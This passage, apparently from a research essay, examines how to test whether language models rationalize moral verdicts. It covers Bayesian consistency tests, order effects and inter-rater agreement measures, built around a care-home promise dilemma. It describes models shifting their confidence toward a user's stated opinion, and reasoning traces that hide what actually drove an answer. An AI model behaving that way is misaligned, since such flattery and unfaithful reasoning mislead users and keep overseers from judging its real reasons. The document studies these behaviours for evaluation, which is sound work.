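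The last column matters most for the two readers because it shows that when a model had moved too little in response to the evidence, the user's opinion pushed it *closer* to the answer its own probabilities implied. In the example, a model that states 0.55 when asked neutrally, and 0.65 when the woman says she thinks she may go, reduces its error from 0.117 to 0.017 by moving toward her opinion. Atwell and colleagues describe such models as right for the wrong reason. They are lucky rationalizers, and a reader who checked only whether their final confidence fitted the evidence would approve of them.

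The plus signs in the table were guaranteed once the researchers selected cases in which the model shifted towards the user, because a probability that is already too high moves further from the right value when it rises. Only the sizes of the changes in that column are informative.

A bigger problem is that the models' answers were not very consistent with their own probabilities, even when nobody offered an opinion. The typical error ranged from 0.197 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.454 for Mistral. It also depended on the wording of the question. Asking Phi-4 how many times out of ten it would call a claim true, instead of asking for a probability, raised its error from 0.257 to 0.512. If the models' stated likelihoods are this unreliable, the posterior calculated from them is a poor standard for judging anything else.

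The calculated posterior also excludes the user's opinion. If a user's view deserves a little weight, a model that gives it that weight will be marked wrong. The woman, like her brother, knows their father, so her view probably deserves more weight than a stranger's.

Atwell and colleagues then trained the smallest Llama model to follow its own probabilities. With one method, the model mostly learned to treat everyone's opinion alike, largely by deferring to strangers as well. The extra shift for users fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the shift for strangers rose from −0.042 to 0.657. The total shift fell only from 1.161 to 0.776, and when the researchers repeated each question five times, it was higher after training than before. A second method, which rewarded whichever of two answers fitted Bayes' rule better, reduced the total shift under both ways of asking.

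### What counts as evidence for a moral claim

The calculation about the trial week used the probability of a successful week given that she may break the promise. That is a strange probability to ask for, because how the week goes depends partly on whether her father is the kind of person who settles easily, but not on whether she is morally allowed to leave. A good week looks more like a reason why she may go now than a sign that she was allowed to go all along.

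The evidence in the *BASIL* experiments also changes the case being judged. For the moral task, a GPT model wrote scenarios that would make an action more likely to be moral or immoral. Two annotators judged about 92% of the sampled moral evidence to be of high quality, so it probably did bear on the actions. But some of the models' errors may come from difficulty with an unnatural question about likelihoods rather than from bias.

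Bayes' rule still applies to moral claims in one sense. Anyone who is unsure both how the week will go and whether she may leave can assign a probability to each combination, and those probabilities ought to fit together. What the rule can't supply is the likelihoods, and these are where the disagreement is. Written in terms of odds, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose both readers start at 50% and then learn about the job offer. The first reader thinks a career counts for a lot and uses a ratio of 2, which takes him to 67%. The second thinks it has no bearing on the promise, so she uses a ratio of 1 and stays at 50%. Both have followed the rule perfectly. A likelihood ratio of 1 is a relevance assumption in numerical form.

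Atwell and colleagues let each reasoner supply the likelihoods, so they don't have to choose between the readers. The test therefore doesn't presuppose a moral verdict, but a rationalizer can supply whatever likelihoods suit the conclusion. A model inclined to please the woman could assign a successful week nine times the probability if she is permitted to go as if she is not, and then update its confidence by exactly the amount that ratio implies. Its probabilities would be coherent, as the values of Street's Caligula are.

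### Why motivated and honest reasoners can look alike

Psychologists have struggled with the same problem for decades. Little and Nunnari (2025) state it formally in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* Someone who knows a person's belief before and after some information still can't tell whether the person followed Bayes' rule without knowing the "true" likelihoods. Political opponents usually judge each other without knowing them. One side sees a news report about a crime by an immigrant as unrepresentative, the other sees it as a fact that people would rather explain away, and each accuses the other of bias.

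Priors cause a similar difficulty. Suppose two people are both 80% confident that the woman may go. One has looked after a parent with dementia and thought about the question for years, and the other just likes her. They read an argument that both consider twice as probable if she may not go as if she may. Each person's odds that she may go fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, which lowers their confidence to 67%. Their confidence changes by the same amount, although one belief rests on experience and the other on affection.

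Someone who starts out confident can also reasonably distrust unwelcome information. Baron and Jost argued this about studies with surprising results, and Hahn and Harris make the same point about anything people learn from others. Hahn and Harris describe a simulation of Bayesian agents who trust a source less when its reports surprise them. Some agents came to believe something false and distrust everyone who disagreed, but most converged on the truth.

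Intuition is a poor guide to which patterns are suspicious. In a well-known kind of experiment, people estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as cancer, learn the average risk, and then estimate again. They seem to revise more after good news than after bad, which looks like wishful thinking. Hahn and Harris reply that the researchers misclassified the news. Suppose a woman believes that the average risk of a disease is 40% and puts her own at 25%, because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the average is 35%. The researchers count this as bad news because 35% is higher than her own estimate. But the average is lower than she thought, so she should lower her own estimate slightly. Simulated agents that are perfectly Bayesian show the same apparent optimism when researchers sort their news this way.

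Hahn and Harris conclude that a bias is interesting only if it is a systematic deviation that makes people less accurate than some other procedure they could actually use. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out a verdict-neutral test, because nobody can measure the accuracy of moral verdicts without knowing which are correct. But rationalization doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since a lucky rationalizer can still reach the correct verdict. Hahn and Harris's point counts more against the idea that every departure from Bayes' rule is a fault worth worrying about than against a verdict-neutral test.

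### Tests that do not need the true likelihoods

Several experiments try to get around the missing likelihoods. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, used a question for which the likelihoods cancel out. People answered factual questions about politically charged subjects such as crime and immigration by giving a number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then got a message saying that the truth was higher or lower than their number, and judged whether the message came from a reliable source. Since they had judged both messages equally likely to be true, a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from whether the message said higher or lower. But people put more trust in messages that suited their politics.

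The design needs a quantity with a true value, and "she may break the promise" isn't one. It could still test the factual steps in a model's moral reasoning trace. If the model's median estimate is that half of people with dementia settle in a care home within three months, it should trust a source reporting "more than half" as much as one reporting "less than half", whoever is asking.

*Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (Lilley and Wheaton, 2024) comes closer to moral questions by asking people in advance how much a fact would matter to them. Its 2,000 participants considered issues such as taxes on the top 1%, gun control and police bias. For each issue, one group gave their opinion, for example on whether taxes on the top 1% should rise. A second group gave theirs after learning a relevant fact, such as the share of income tax that the top 1% pay. A third group said what their opinion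 would be if that fact were true.

People claimed to be quite open-minded, and the opinions they said they would hold if a fact were true differed clearly from the opinions of those who had heard nothing. But people who learned that the fact was true gave much the same opinions as those who had heard nothing. This gap between hypothetical and actual opinions came mainly from facts that were unwelcome to the person's political side.

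This test is promising because the two readers can each decide what is relevant before they know which side it will help. Someone could ask the model in one run what it would conclude if the father hated the trial week, and in another run tell it that he did. If the first answer is that the woman would have to keep her promise, but the second gives a reason she need not, both readers have grounds for suspicion.

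Such a mismatch doesn't prove rationalization. People may be bad at predicting their own opinions, or may want to seem open-minded when the question is only hypothetical, as Lilley and Wheaton suspect. Someone might also say that a bad week would settle the matter, live through one, and then reconsider, realising that a single week is weak evidence about the following years. This explanation is harder to believe if such realisations mostly follow unwelcome facts, but that pattern, again, can only be seen across many cases.

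Committing people to an opinion in advance reduced the gap. Those who had stated a hypothetical opinion mostly kept it when they learned the fact, but they showed just as much bias on a closely related question they hadn't been asked beforehand. A week later, some of the bias had returned even on the original question.

Little and Nunnari use a property of Bayes' rule that holds whatever the likelihoods are. Multiplying the odds by two ratios gives the same result in either order, so the order in which someone learns two things shouldn't affect their final belief. In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot proposals and saw which party's politicians supported each one, either before or after reading an argument about it. Support from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. But party support had no more influence when it came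 first, which suggests that participants treated it as information and not as a signal to read the argument differently.

In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposal, and learned their side either before or after reading the information. People assigned to argue in favour were more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people assigned to argue against it, by about 7% if they learned their side after reading and nearly 12% if they learned it before. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how they took in the evidence, which is close to the biased assessment in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition.

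This test can use the job offer without settling whether it is relevant. Suppose the share of "she may" verdicts rises by 15 percentage points when a model receives the news about the job after assessing the father's situation, and by 30 when it receives the news before assessing anything. The readers disagree about whether a career is a reason to break a promise, but they can agree that the timing of the news doesn't change how good a reason it is. The extra 15 points suggest that the job also affected how the model judged everything else.

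There are other possible explanations. Little and Nunnari note that people remember the beginning and end of a list best, and language models may also be sensitive to position. Wang and Koch found that models tend to stand by answers credited to them, so a model that has already written an assessment may resist any later information. To rule these explanations out, a tester would have to move a fact that nobody cares about to the same positions and see whether its effect changes as much.

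Even a careful version of this test would miss a motive that affects only the prior. Little and Nunnari note that someone whose wishes raised their starting confidence, but who then handled every piece of information fairly, would respond to any series of evidence exactly as an honest person with the same prior would. They think almost no design could detect this, but that it matters less in the long run because people who keep receiving evidence eventually converge. That is more reassuring for factual questions than for moral ones, where people with different priors might never agree on what the evidence is. If training left the care-home model 90% confident that people may break burdensome promises, and the model then weighed the father's situation fairly, it wouldn't be rationalizing on Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition, even though it would still give the woman the answer its training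 favoured.

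## What disagreement between human raters shows

Researchers can ask people to read a model's traces and say which ones look like rationalization, instead of experimenting on the model. If people with opposite views about the woman's promise gave the same traces the same labels, that would be good evidence that the labels don't depend on the verdict. If they gave different labels, researchers would need to know why.

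### How researchers measure agreement

A labelling study usually starts with written instructions that define each label. Two or more raters then independently label the same traces, either as wholes or step by step, and the researchers compare their labels.

The obvious measure is the share of traces on which the raters agree, but two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

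κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Amara and Ben label 100 traces, and each calls half of them rationalization.

| | Ben: rationalization | Ben: not rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Amara: rationalization | 35 | 15 |
| Amara: not rationalization | 15 | 35 |

The two raters agree on 70 of the 100 traces. Each labels half the traces "rationalization", so if their labels were unrelated, both would say "rationalization" about 25 times (0.5 × 0.5 × 100) and both would say "not" about 25 times, for about 50 agreements by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

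Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly every trace gets the same label. Suppose Amara calls 5 of the 100 traces rationalization and Ben calls none of them that. They agree on 95, but because Ben always gives the same answer, chance agreement is also 95% and kappa is zero. Something similar happened in *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models help professionals break their own codes of ethics. Specialists rated the quality of the test requests, and one rating made up 98.2% of their answers. Even the pair who agreed least gave the same rating 94.9% of the time, yet kappa was 0.000.

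There were so few poor requests that the ratings are weak evidence of whether the specialists could have recognised one, so that zero doesn't mean they were guessing. Anichkov and colleagues relied mainly on Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to lopsided labels. For Amara and Ben it is 0.95. *AVCORP* (2026) uses an adjusted kappa that, with two labels, is twice the raw agreement minus one, or 0.90 in this example. Neither figure would help anyone decide whether Amara was right about her five traces.

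Agreement between raters also depends on how researchers put the question. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 paid raters read conversations between AI agents, and 53 of the 300 conversations had two raters. When raters answered yes-or-no questions from the conversation alone, they agreed 68% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.27. When they saw an automated scorer's labels and said whether each was correct, they agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 56% for the yes-or-no questions and 72% for the labels. It was higher for the labels because raters approved most of them. A study that only asks people to confirm its labels can therefore easily look more reliable than it is.

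### Agreement when raters have a standard to apply

Labelling should be easier when the correct answer is known independently of the trace. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pushed models towards wrong answers to questions about images. Every question had a known answer, so moving towards the user's suggestion always meant moving away from the truth. Even so, the two language models that labelled the responses disagreed in about one case in five, either about whether the reasoning or the answer was sycophantic or about where the reasoning first went wrong.

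Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, come closest to a published check on labels for rationalization. One of them rated 50 traces from 1 (genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning), and they compared these ratings with those of a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The ratings matched exactly on 27 traces, were within one point on 46, and were at opposite ends of the scale on one. When Howe and Carroll split the ratings into two groups, 1–2 and 3–5, kappa was 0.80.

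That is high, but the traces were about whether to take a reward now or a larger one later, and the judge had the rules the model was meant to follow, which favoured waiting. It could look for places where the model twisted those rules to recommend the immediate reward. Nobody could write an equivalent rule for the care-home case without first deciding how much the promise counts. The human rater was one of the researchers, so the result doesn't show that an outsider would have given similar ratings.

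Raters can disagree even when they are given a written standard. *TenetBench* gave three specialists the exact clause that an answer might violate, and all three agreed in 75% of cases on whether the answer violated it. To check that their model judge was using the clause, Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that the judge had marked as violations and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge then found no violation in 91% of them. Researchers could run the same test with people, to see whether raters apply the standard they are given or their own opinion of the answer.

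### Agreement about moral reasoning

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three graduate research assistants rate items in three tasks. The assistants had taken ethics courses or had some background in moral philosophy. Each rated 30 items per task, including 20 that all three assistants rated.

In the attribution task, the raters divided 100 points among five ethical theories to show how far each step of a trace drew on each theory. The average cosine similarity between their scores and a model scorer's was 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. The model often divided the points fairly evenly, which makes a high similarity easy to reach without close agreement. For example, it gave one step 35, 20, 25, 10 and 10 points. Someone who gave every theory 20 points without reading the step would have a similarity of 0.90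 with those scores.

In the transition task, the assistants judged whether a shift from one theory to another was logically justified, and they said yes in 94.4% of 90 judgements. The model scorer's results were apparently almost the opposite. Its scores averaged about 0.19, where 1 means full confidence that every shift was justified. About 17% of traces had no shifts and automatically scored 1, so the rest must have averaged around 0.02. Huang and colleagues treat the human judgements as validating the shifts that the model detected. But if the assistants were right that nearly all the shifts were justified, the model's scores are a very poor guide to justification.

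The assistants did worst on the coherence task. They rated each trace from 0 to 100 and were told to give 85 to 100 if it kept to one theory and 20 to 50 if it switched three or more times. Only 23 of the 90 ratings were in the prescribed range, and 35 were exactly 80. The average was about 81 whether the trace kept to one theory, left it and came back, or switched constantly. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same item nearly the same score but different items different scores, was 0.395.

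Huang and colleagues say they can't tell whether readers fail to notice switching or whether the form was too coarse to record it. The assistants may also have noticed the switching and seen nothing wrong with it. The care-home trace starts with the father's reliance on a promise and moves to his safety, and many people would call that thorough. If so, the assistants were rejecting the idea of good reasoning behind the instructions more than misapplying them.

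People can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements on 500 short moral scenarios, each judged by three annotators from a pool of five. The annotators gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time (multi-rater kappa of 0.755). For some scenarios, they also chose the moral principles that supported their verdict, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The overlap between two annotators' principles (the number both chose divided by the number either chose) averaged 0.42 for everyday wrongs and 0.27 for cases about duties and excuses.

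Low overlap isn't always disagreement. If one person picks "harm" and another picks "harm" and "respect", their overlap is 0.5, although they may not disagree. But some differences were more substantial, especially between people and models. In the cases about duties, people chose promise-keeping more often than any other principle, while models chose it much less often. In one case, someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon says no because he walked it yesterday. All three annotators rejected this excuse as irrelevant to the duty, while several models rejected it as morally wrong.

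This matters for labelling traces because a rater can accept a verdict and still think the argument for it relies on the wrong reason. Suppose two raters both think the woman must keep her promise, the first because her father relied on it and the second because moving would frighten him. A trace that reaches their verdict by discussing only his fear may satisfy the second rater but look like an excuse to the first. Machidon and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge somebody else's reasoning, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

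Another approach is to label how a conversation affects the user's moral thinking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which people might hand over their judgement to the model Claude. Their scale for value judgements runs from conversations in which Claude helps someone clarify their own values to ones in which the person systematically leaves moral judgement to it. The scale is meant to distinguish people who work out their own values from people who simply adopt Claude's.

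A rater could apply this scale to the care-home conversation without having an opinion about the promise. But if the woman ends up thinking that her father's safety matters most, the rater can't easily tell whether she discovered this for herself or absorbed it from the conversation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people's authentic values usually aren't visible in a transcript, so they mostly measure the *potential* for distortion. They also hold that people have to discover their values for themselves. Someone who thinks there is a correct answer about the promise might reply that a person who accepts good moral advice has also learned something.

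The check on the labels used one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven four-level scales. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74.3% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96.3%. Coming within one level is a loose standard, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the check can't show whether people would have disagreed with each other.

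### How a rater's own verdict could affect the label

None of these studies tests whether people see rationalization mainly in conclusions they reject, but psychological research gives good reason to expect it. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) found that people regard those who disagree with them as biased. This led them to favour more hostile responses, which made them look more biased to the other side. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) had earlier described a *bias blind spot*, the tendency to think that biases affect other people more than oneself. A rater with this blind spot will probably trust her impression that a trace is slanted without asking whether that impression came from her own opinion about the promise.

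These findings are about how people judge other people. Research on *belief bias* is closer to the labelling task because it is about how people judge arguments. *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) asked people whether conclusions followed logically from the premises. The percentages below show how often people accepted each kind of argument.

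| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People could tell valid arguments from invalid ones to some extent, but they accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. These were clearly errors, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is believable, but there is no comparable standard for checking whether a label for rationalization is correct.

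A rater might also recognise a bias and approve of it. In *People Recognize and Condone Their Own Morally Motivated Reasoning* (2023), Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people who favoured a belief for moral reasons often knew that this had influenced them, and still thought they had reasoned as they should. This is an exception to the bias blind spot. If people are as tolerant of bias in texts, the reader who likes the care-home verdict might admit that the model was biased towards comforting an exhausted daughter, and think this was right. He would then refuse to call the trace a rationalization, even though he and the second reader agree about what influenced it.

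### Three sources of disagreement

Raters can disagree for at least three reasons, and a kappa of 0.4 could come from any of them.

The simplest source of disagreement is **noise**. A rater skims a paragraph, gets tired, or finds the case so close that she would label it differently next week. Noise matters less if researchers use more raters and average their labels.

Raters may also define rationalization differently. One might apply the label to any trace that defends an answer the model had already settled on, while another follows Schwitzgebel and Ellis and requires a biased search. Raters who share a definition might still differ in how much evidence they need. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), one person and a model judge labelled 100 traces in which models assessed a source. The judge labelled 79 traces as deferring to the source and the person labelled 54, with a kappa of 0.39.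 These figures imply that they disagreed on about 29 traces and that only the judge applied the label in about 27 of those, a much more lopsided split than random errors would produce.

Clearer instructions can help raters agree. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), two annotators labelled how models had reasoned about logic problems. Revising the labels raised their agreement (kappa) from 0.29 to 0.48 for a model that writes out long reasoning, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for one that doesn't. Such gains can be misleading, though. In *BiasTrace* (2026), two annotators labelled 12 traces, refined their instructions, and then calculated their final agreement on the same 12, which may only show that they had settled those cases.

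The remaining source of disagreement is **dependence on the rater's own verdict**. Averaging over more raters won't remove this dependence if most of them hold the same verdict, and a clearer definition may not help either. Two raters can accept Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition of rationalization and still judge a search for reasons biased only when they dislike its conclusion.

### A test with mirrored traces

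To tell these sources apart, researchers could record each rater's verdict and then show the rater one of two *mirrored traces*, which use the same considerations to reach opposite conclusions. For example, the care-home trace could be paired with one that concludes the woman must keep her promise.

The raters should give their verdicts before they read a trace, preferably weeks before and mixed in with other dilemmas. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that written rationales change how plausible people find an answer. If raters gave their verdicts afterwards, a persuasive trace could convince them of both its conclusion and its reasoning, and the researchers would mistake this for dependence on a prior verdict. Each rater should see only one trace of the pair, because people who see both may make their answers consistent, as Uhlmann's students did with the two trolley cases.

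A month later, the same people would label the same trace again. They would also label traces on non-moral questions where the researchers had planted a hint, and so knew what had changed the answer. The repeated labels would measure noise, and the traces with planted hints would show how readily each rater calls something rationalization when no moral verdict is involved.

The figures in this table are invented. They show what the results might look like if one source of disagreement dominated.

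| Main source of disagreement | Called rationalization when the trace reaches the rater's own verdict | Called rationalization when it reaches the opposite verdict | Same label a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 45% | 45% | 51% |
| Different ideas of rationalization | 45% | 45% | 95% |
| Dependence on the rater's verdict | 25% | 65% | 95% |

If raters have different ideas of rationalization, the two averages of 45% combine people who apply the label to almost everything with people who hardly ever use it, though each person is consistent. If labels depend on the verdict, the same people apply the label more often when they dislike the conclusion, here by 40 percentage points.

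The two traces don't have to be equally good for this to work. Suppose the trace that concludes "she must" is clumsier, which makes everyone 10 points more likely to call it rationalization. Raters who think she may break the promise now apply the label to 25% of the traces that reach their own conclusion and 75% of those that reach the opposite one. For raters who think she must keep it, the figures are 35% and 65%. The gaps are 50 and 30 points, so the average is still 40. A difference in overall strictness between the two groups also cancels out, because the calculation compares each group with itself.

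A harder problem is that raters' views about relevance tend to correlate with their verdicts. The second reader may call the care-home trace a rationalization because she thinks a change in the father's needs can't release anyone from a promise. Her label would count as verdict-dependent in the table even if she never consulted her verdict. To separate the influence of verdicts from that of views about relevance, researchers would have to ask raters in advance which considerations they think are relevant, then compare raters who share a verdict but differ about relevance. The low overlap in reasons that Machidon and colleagues found suggests that there are plenty of such people. Raters should also say separately whether something other than reasons steered the trace and whether that was a fault, since they might agree about the first and not the second.

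No published study appears to have done this with moral reasoning traces. Machidon and colleagues recorded people's verdicts but had them label only their own reasons. *MoReBench* compared expert arguments for opposite conclusions, but scored them against rubrics rather than asking readers with known opinions whether the arguments seemed rationalized. The annotators for *AVCORP* compared pairs of traces from a game in which a model tries to work out which players are secretly on the "Evil" side. The record of a game often fits several answers, so they were told to score the reasoning and not the correctness of its conclusion. The researchers also balanced which trace appeared first. These precautions are sensible, but the annotators presumably had no stake in which players were on the "Evil" side.

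Cost may be part of the reason. To have a good chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points, researchers would need roughly 200 independent labels for each combination of rater's verdict and trace, or 800 in total. Most of the labelling studies described here had between one and eight human raters, which can be enough to check whether a model applies labels as its developers intended, but is far too few to compare people with opposing moral views.

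### When the verdict is evidence about the reasoning

If someone ran the experiment and found a gap, that wouldn't necessarily mean the raters had made a mistake, because a bad conclusion can be evidence of bad reasoning. A teacher who sees a wrong answer to a long division problem has good reason to suspect a slip before reading the working. Kelly defends a similar view about charges of bias.

How large a gap this justifies depends on how sure the rater is. Suppose 30% of traces are rationalizations. Honest reasoning reaches the correct verdict 80% of the time, and rationalization reaches it 50% of the time. If a rater is certain that a trace's verdict is wrong, the probability that it is a rationalization rises to

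(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.29 = 52%

If she is certain that the verdict is right, the probability falls to 21%, so a gap of 31 points would be rational for her. But if she is only 60% confident that the woman must keep her promise, the same rule gives a probability of 33% for a trace that concludes "she may" and 28% for one that concludes "she must", so the gap should be only 5 points.

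These figures also leave out the trace. Once the teacher has read the pupil's working and found each line correct, the wrong answer should mostly make her check the working again. Similarly, a rater who has read the whole trace should rely on the verdict only to judge what the text leaves out. With a language model that could be a lot, since a trace may omit what actually drove the answer.

A rater may be more likely to call a verdict a rationalization when she disagrees with it. Researchers could compare that gap with the gap her stated confidence would justify. A rater who is 60% sure of her verdict about the promise but 40 percentage points more likely to call the opposite verdict a rationalization is overreacting, whichever verdict is correct. This comparison wouldn't catch a rater who is certain of her verdict, even though her certainty may be the mistake if the question is contested.

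The calculation also assumes that honest reasoning usually gets moral questions right, which is plausible for easy questions. But when a question divides careful people about equally, at least half of them are wrong if there is one right answer, and many of them presumably reasoned honestly. If honest reasoning reaches the correct verdict only half the time, just as rationalization does, the verdict is no evidence about which of them produced the trace. The true rate would be hard to find without an agreed list of correct verdicts. A rater who treats the conclusion as strong evidence is therefore assuming both that she is right about the promise and that people who think honestly about such promises tend to agree with her.

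Labels that depend on the verdict also have a practical problem, even when it is rational for them to do so. Researchers who collect labels for rationalization usually want to learn something about a model's reasoning that its answers don't show. If raters mark down traces for reaching conclusions they consider wrong, the labels partly repeat the raters' moral opinions. A developer who trained a model on these labels would believe it was learning to reason honestly when it was learning to agree with the raters.

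### Agreement among like-minded raters

High agreement is reassuring only if the raters could have been expected to disagree. In an extreme case, every rater calls a trace rationalization exactly when it reaches the verdict they reject. Suppose half of 100 traces conclude that a promise binds and half that it has lapsed. Two raters who think all these promises bind will agree on every trace, and their kappa will be 1. Either of them would disagree on every trace with a rater who thinks all the promises have lapsed, and that pair's kappa would be −1. Both pairs' labels depend entirely on the verdict, but the first pair would look like ideal raters.

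Studies often make raters more alike on purpose. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels sentences in traces about harmful requests, and one of its labels is "Intent Rationalization". Eight people labelled 13 traces in two groups of four, with high agreement (kappas of 0.74 and 0.80). But the researchers had chosen these eight by testing whether they could apply the labels as intended, including to sentences that might be either rationalization or just an acknowledgement of risk. This is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, but it screens out people who would draw the line elsewhere, so the high kappas don't show that people in general would recognise rationalization in the same places.

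Raters can also have similar backgrounds without anyone intending it. The five annotators in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* came from a broadly Central European background, and the three in Huang and colleagues' study were all graduate research assistants. If all the raters on a panel think that adult children owe their parents personal care, they may find the care-home trace suspiciously convenient. Adding ten more raters from the same background would make the label more stable but no more neutral.

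Researchers who want to claim neutrality should recruit people on both sides of the question and report agreement within and between the sides separately. Suppose raters who think the woman must keep her promise agree with each other at a kappa of 0.8, but with raters on the other side at only 0.2. That difference is the most important result, and it would be lost in an overall figure of about 0.5. If kappa were 0.8 both within and between sides, the second reader could no longer say that people defend the trace only because they like its verdict. Both sides might still share an unquestioned assumption, such as that what the father said years ago counts for more than what he seems to want now.
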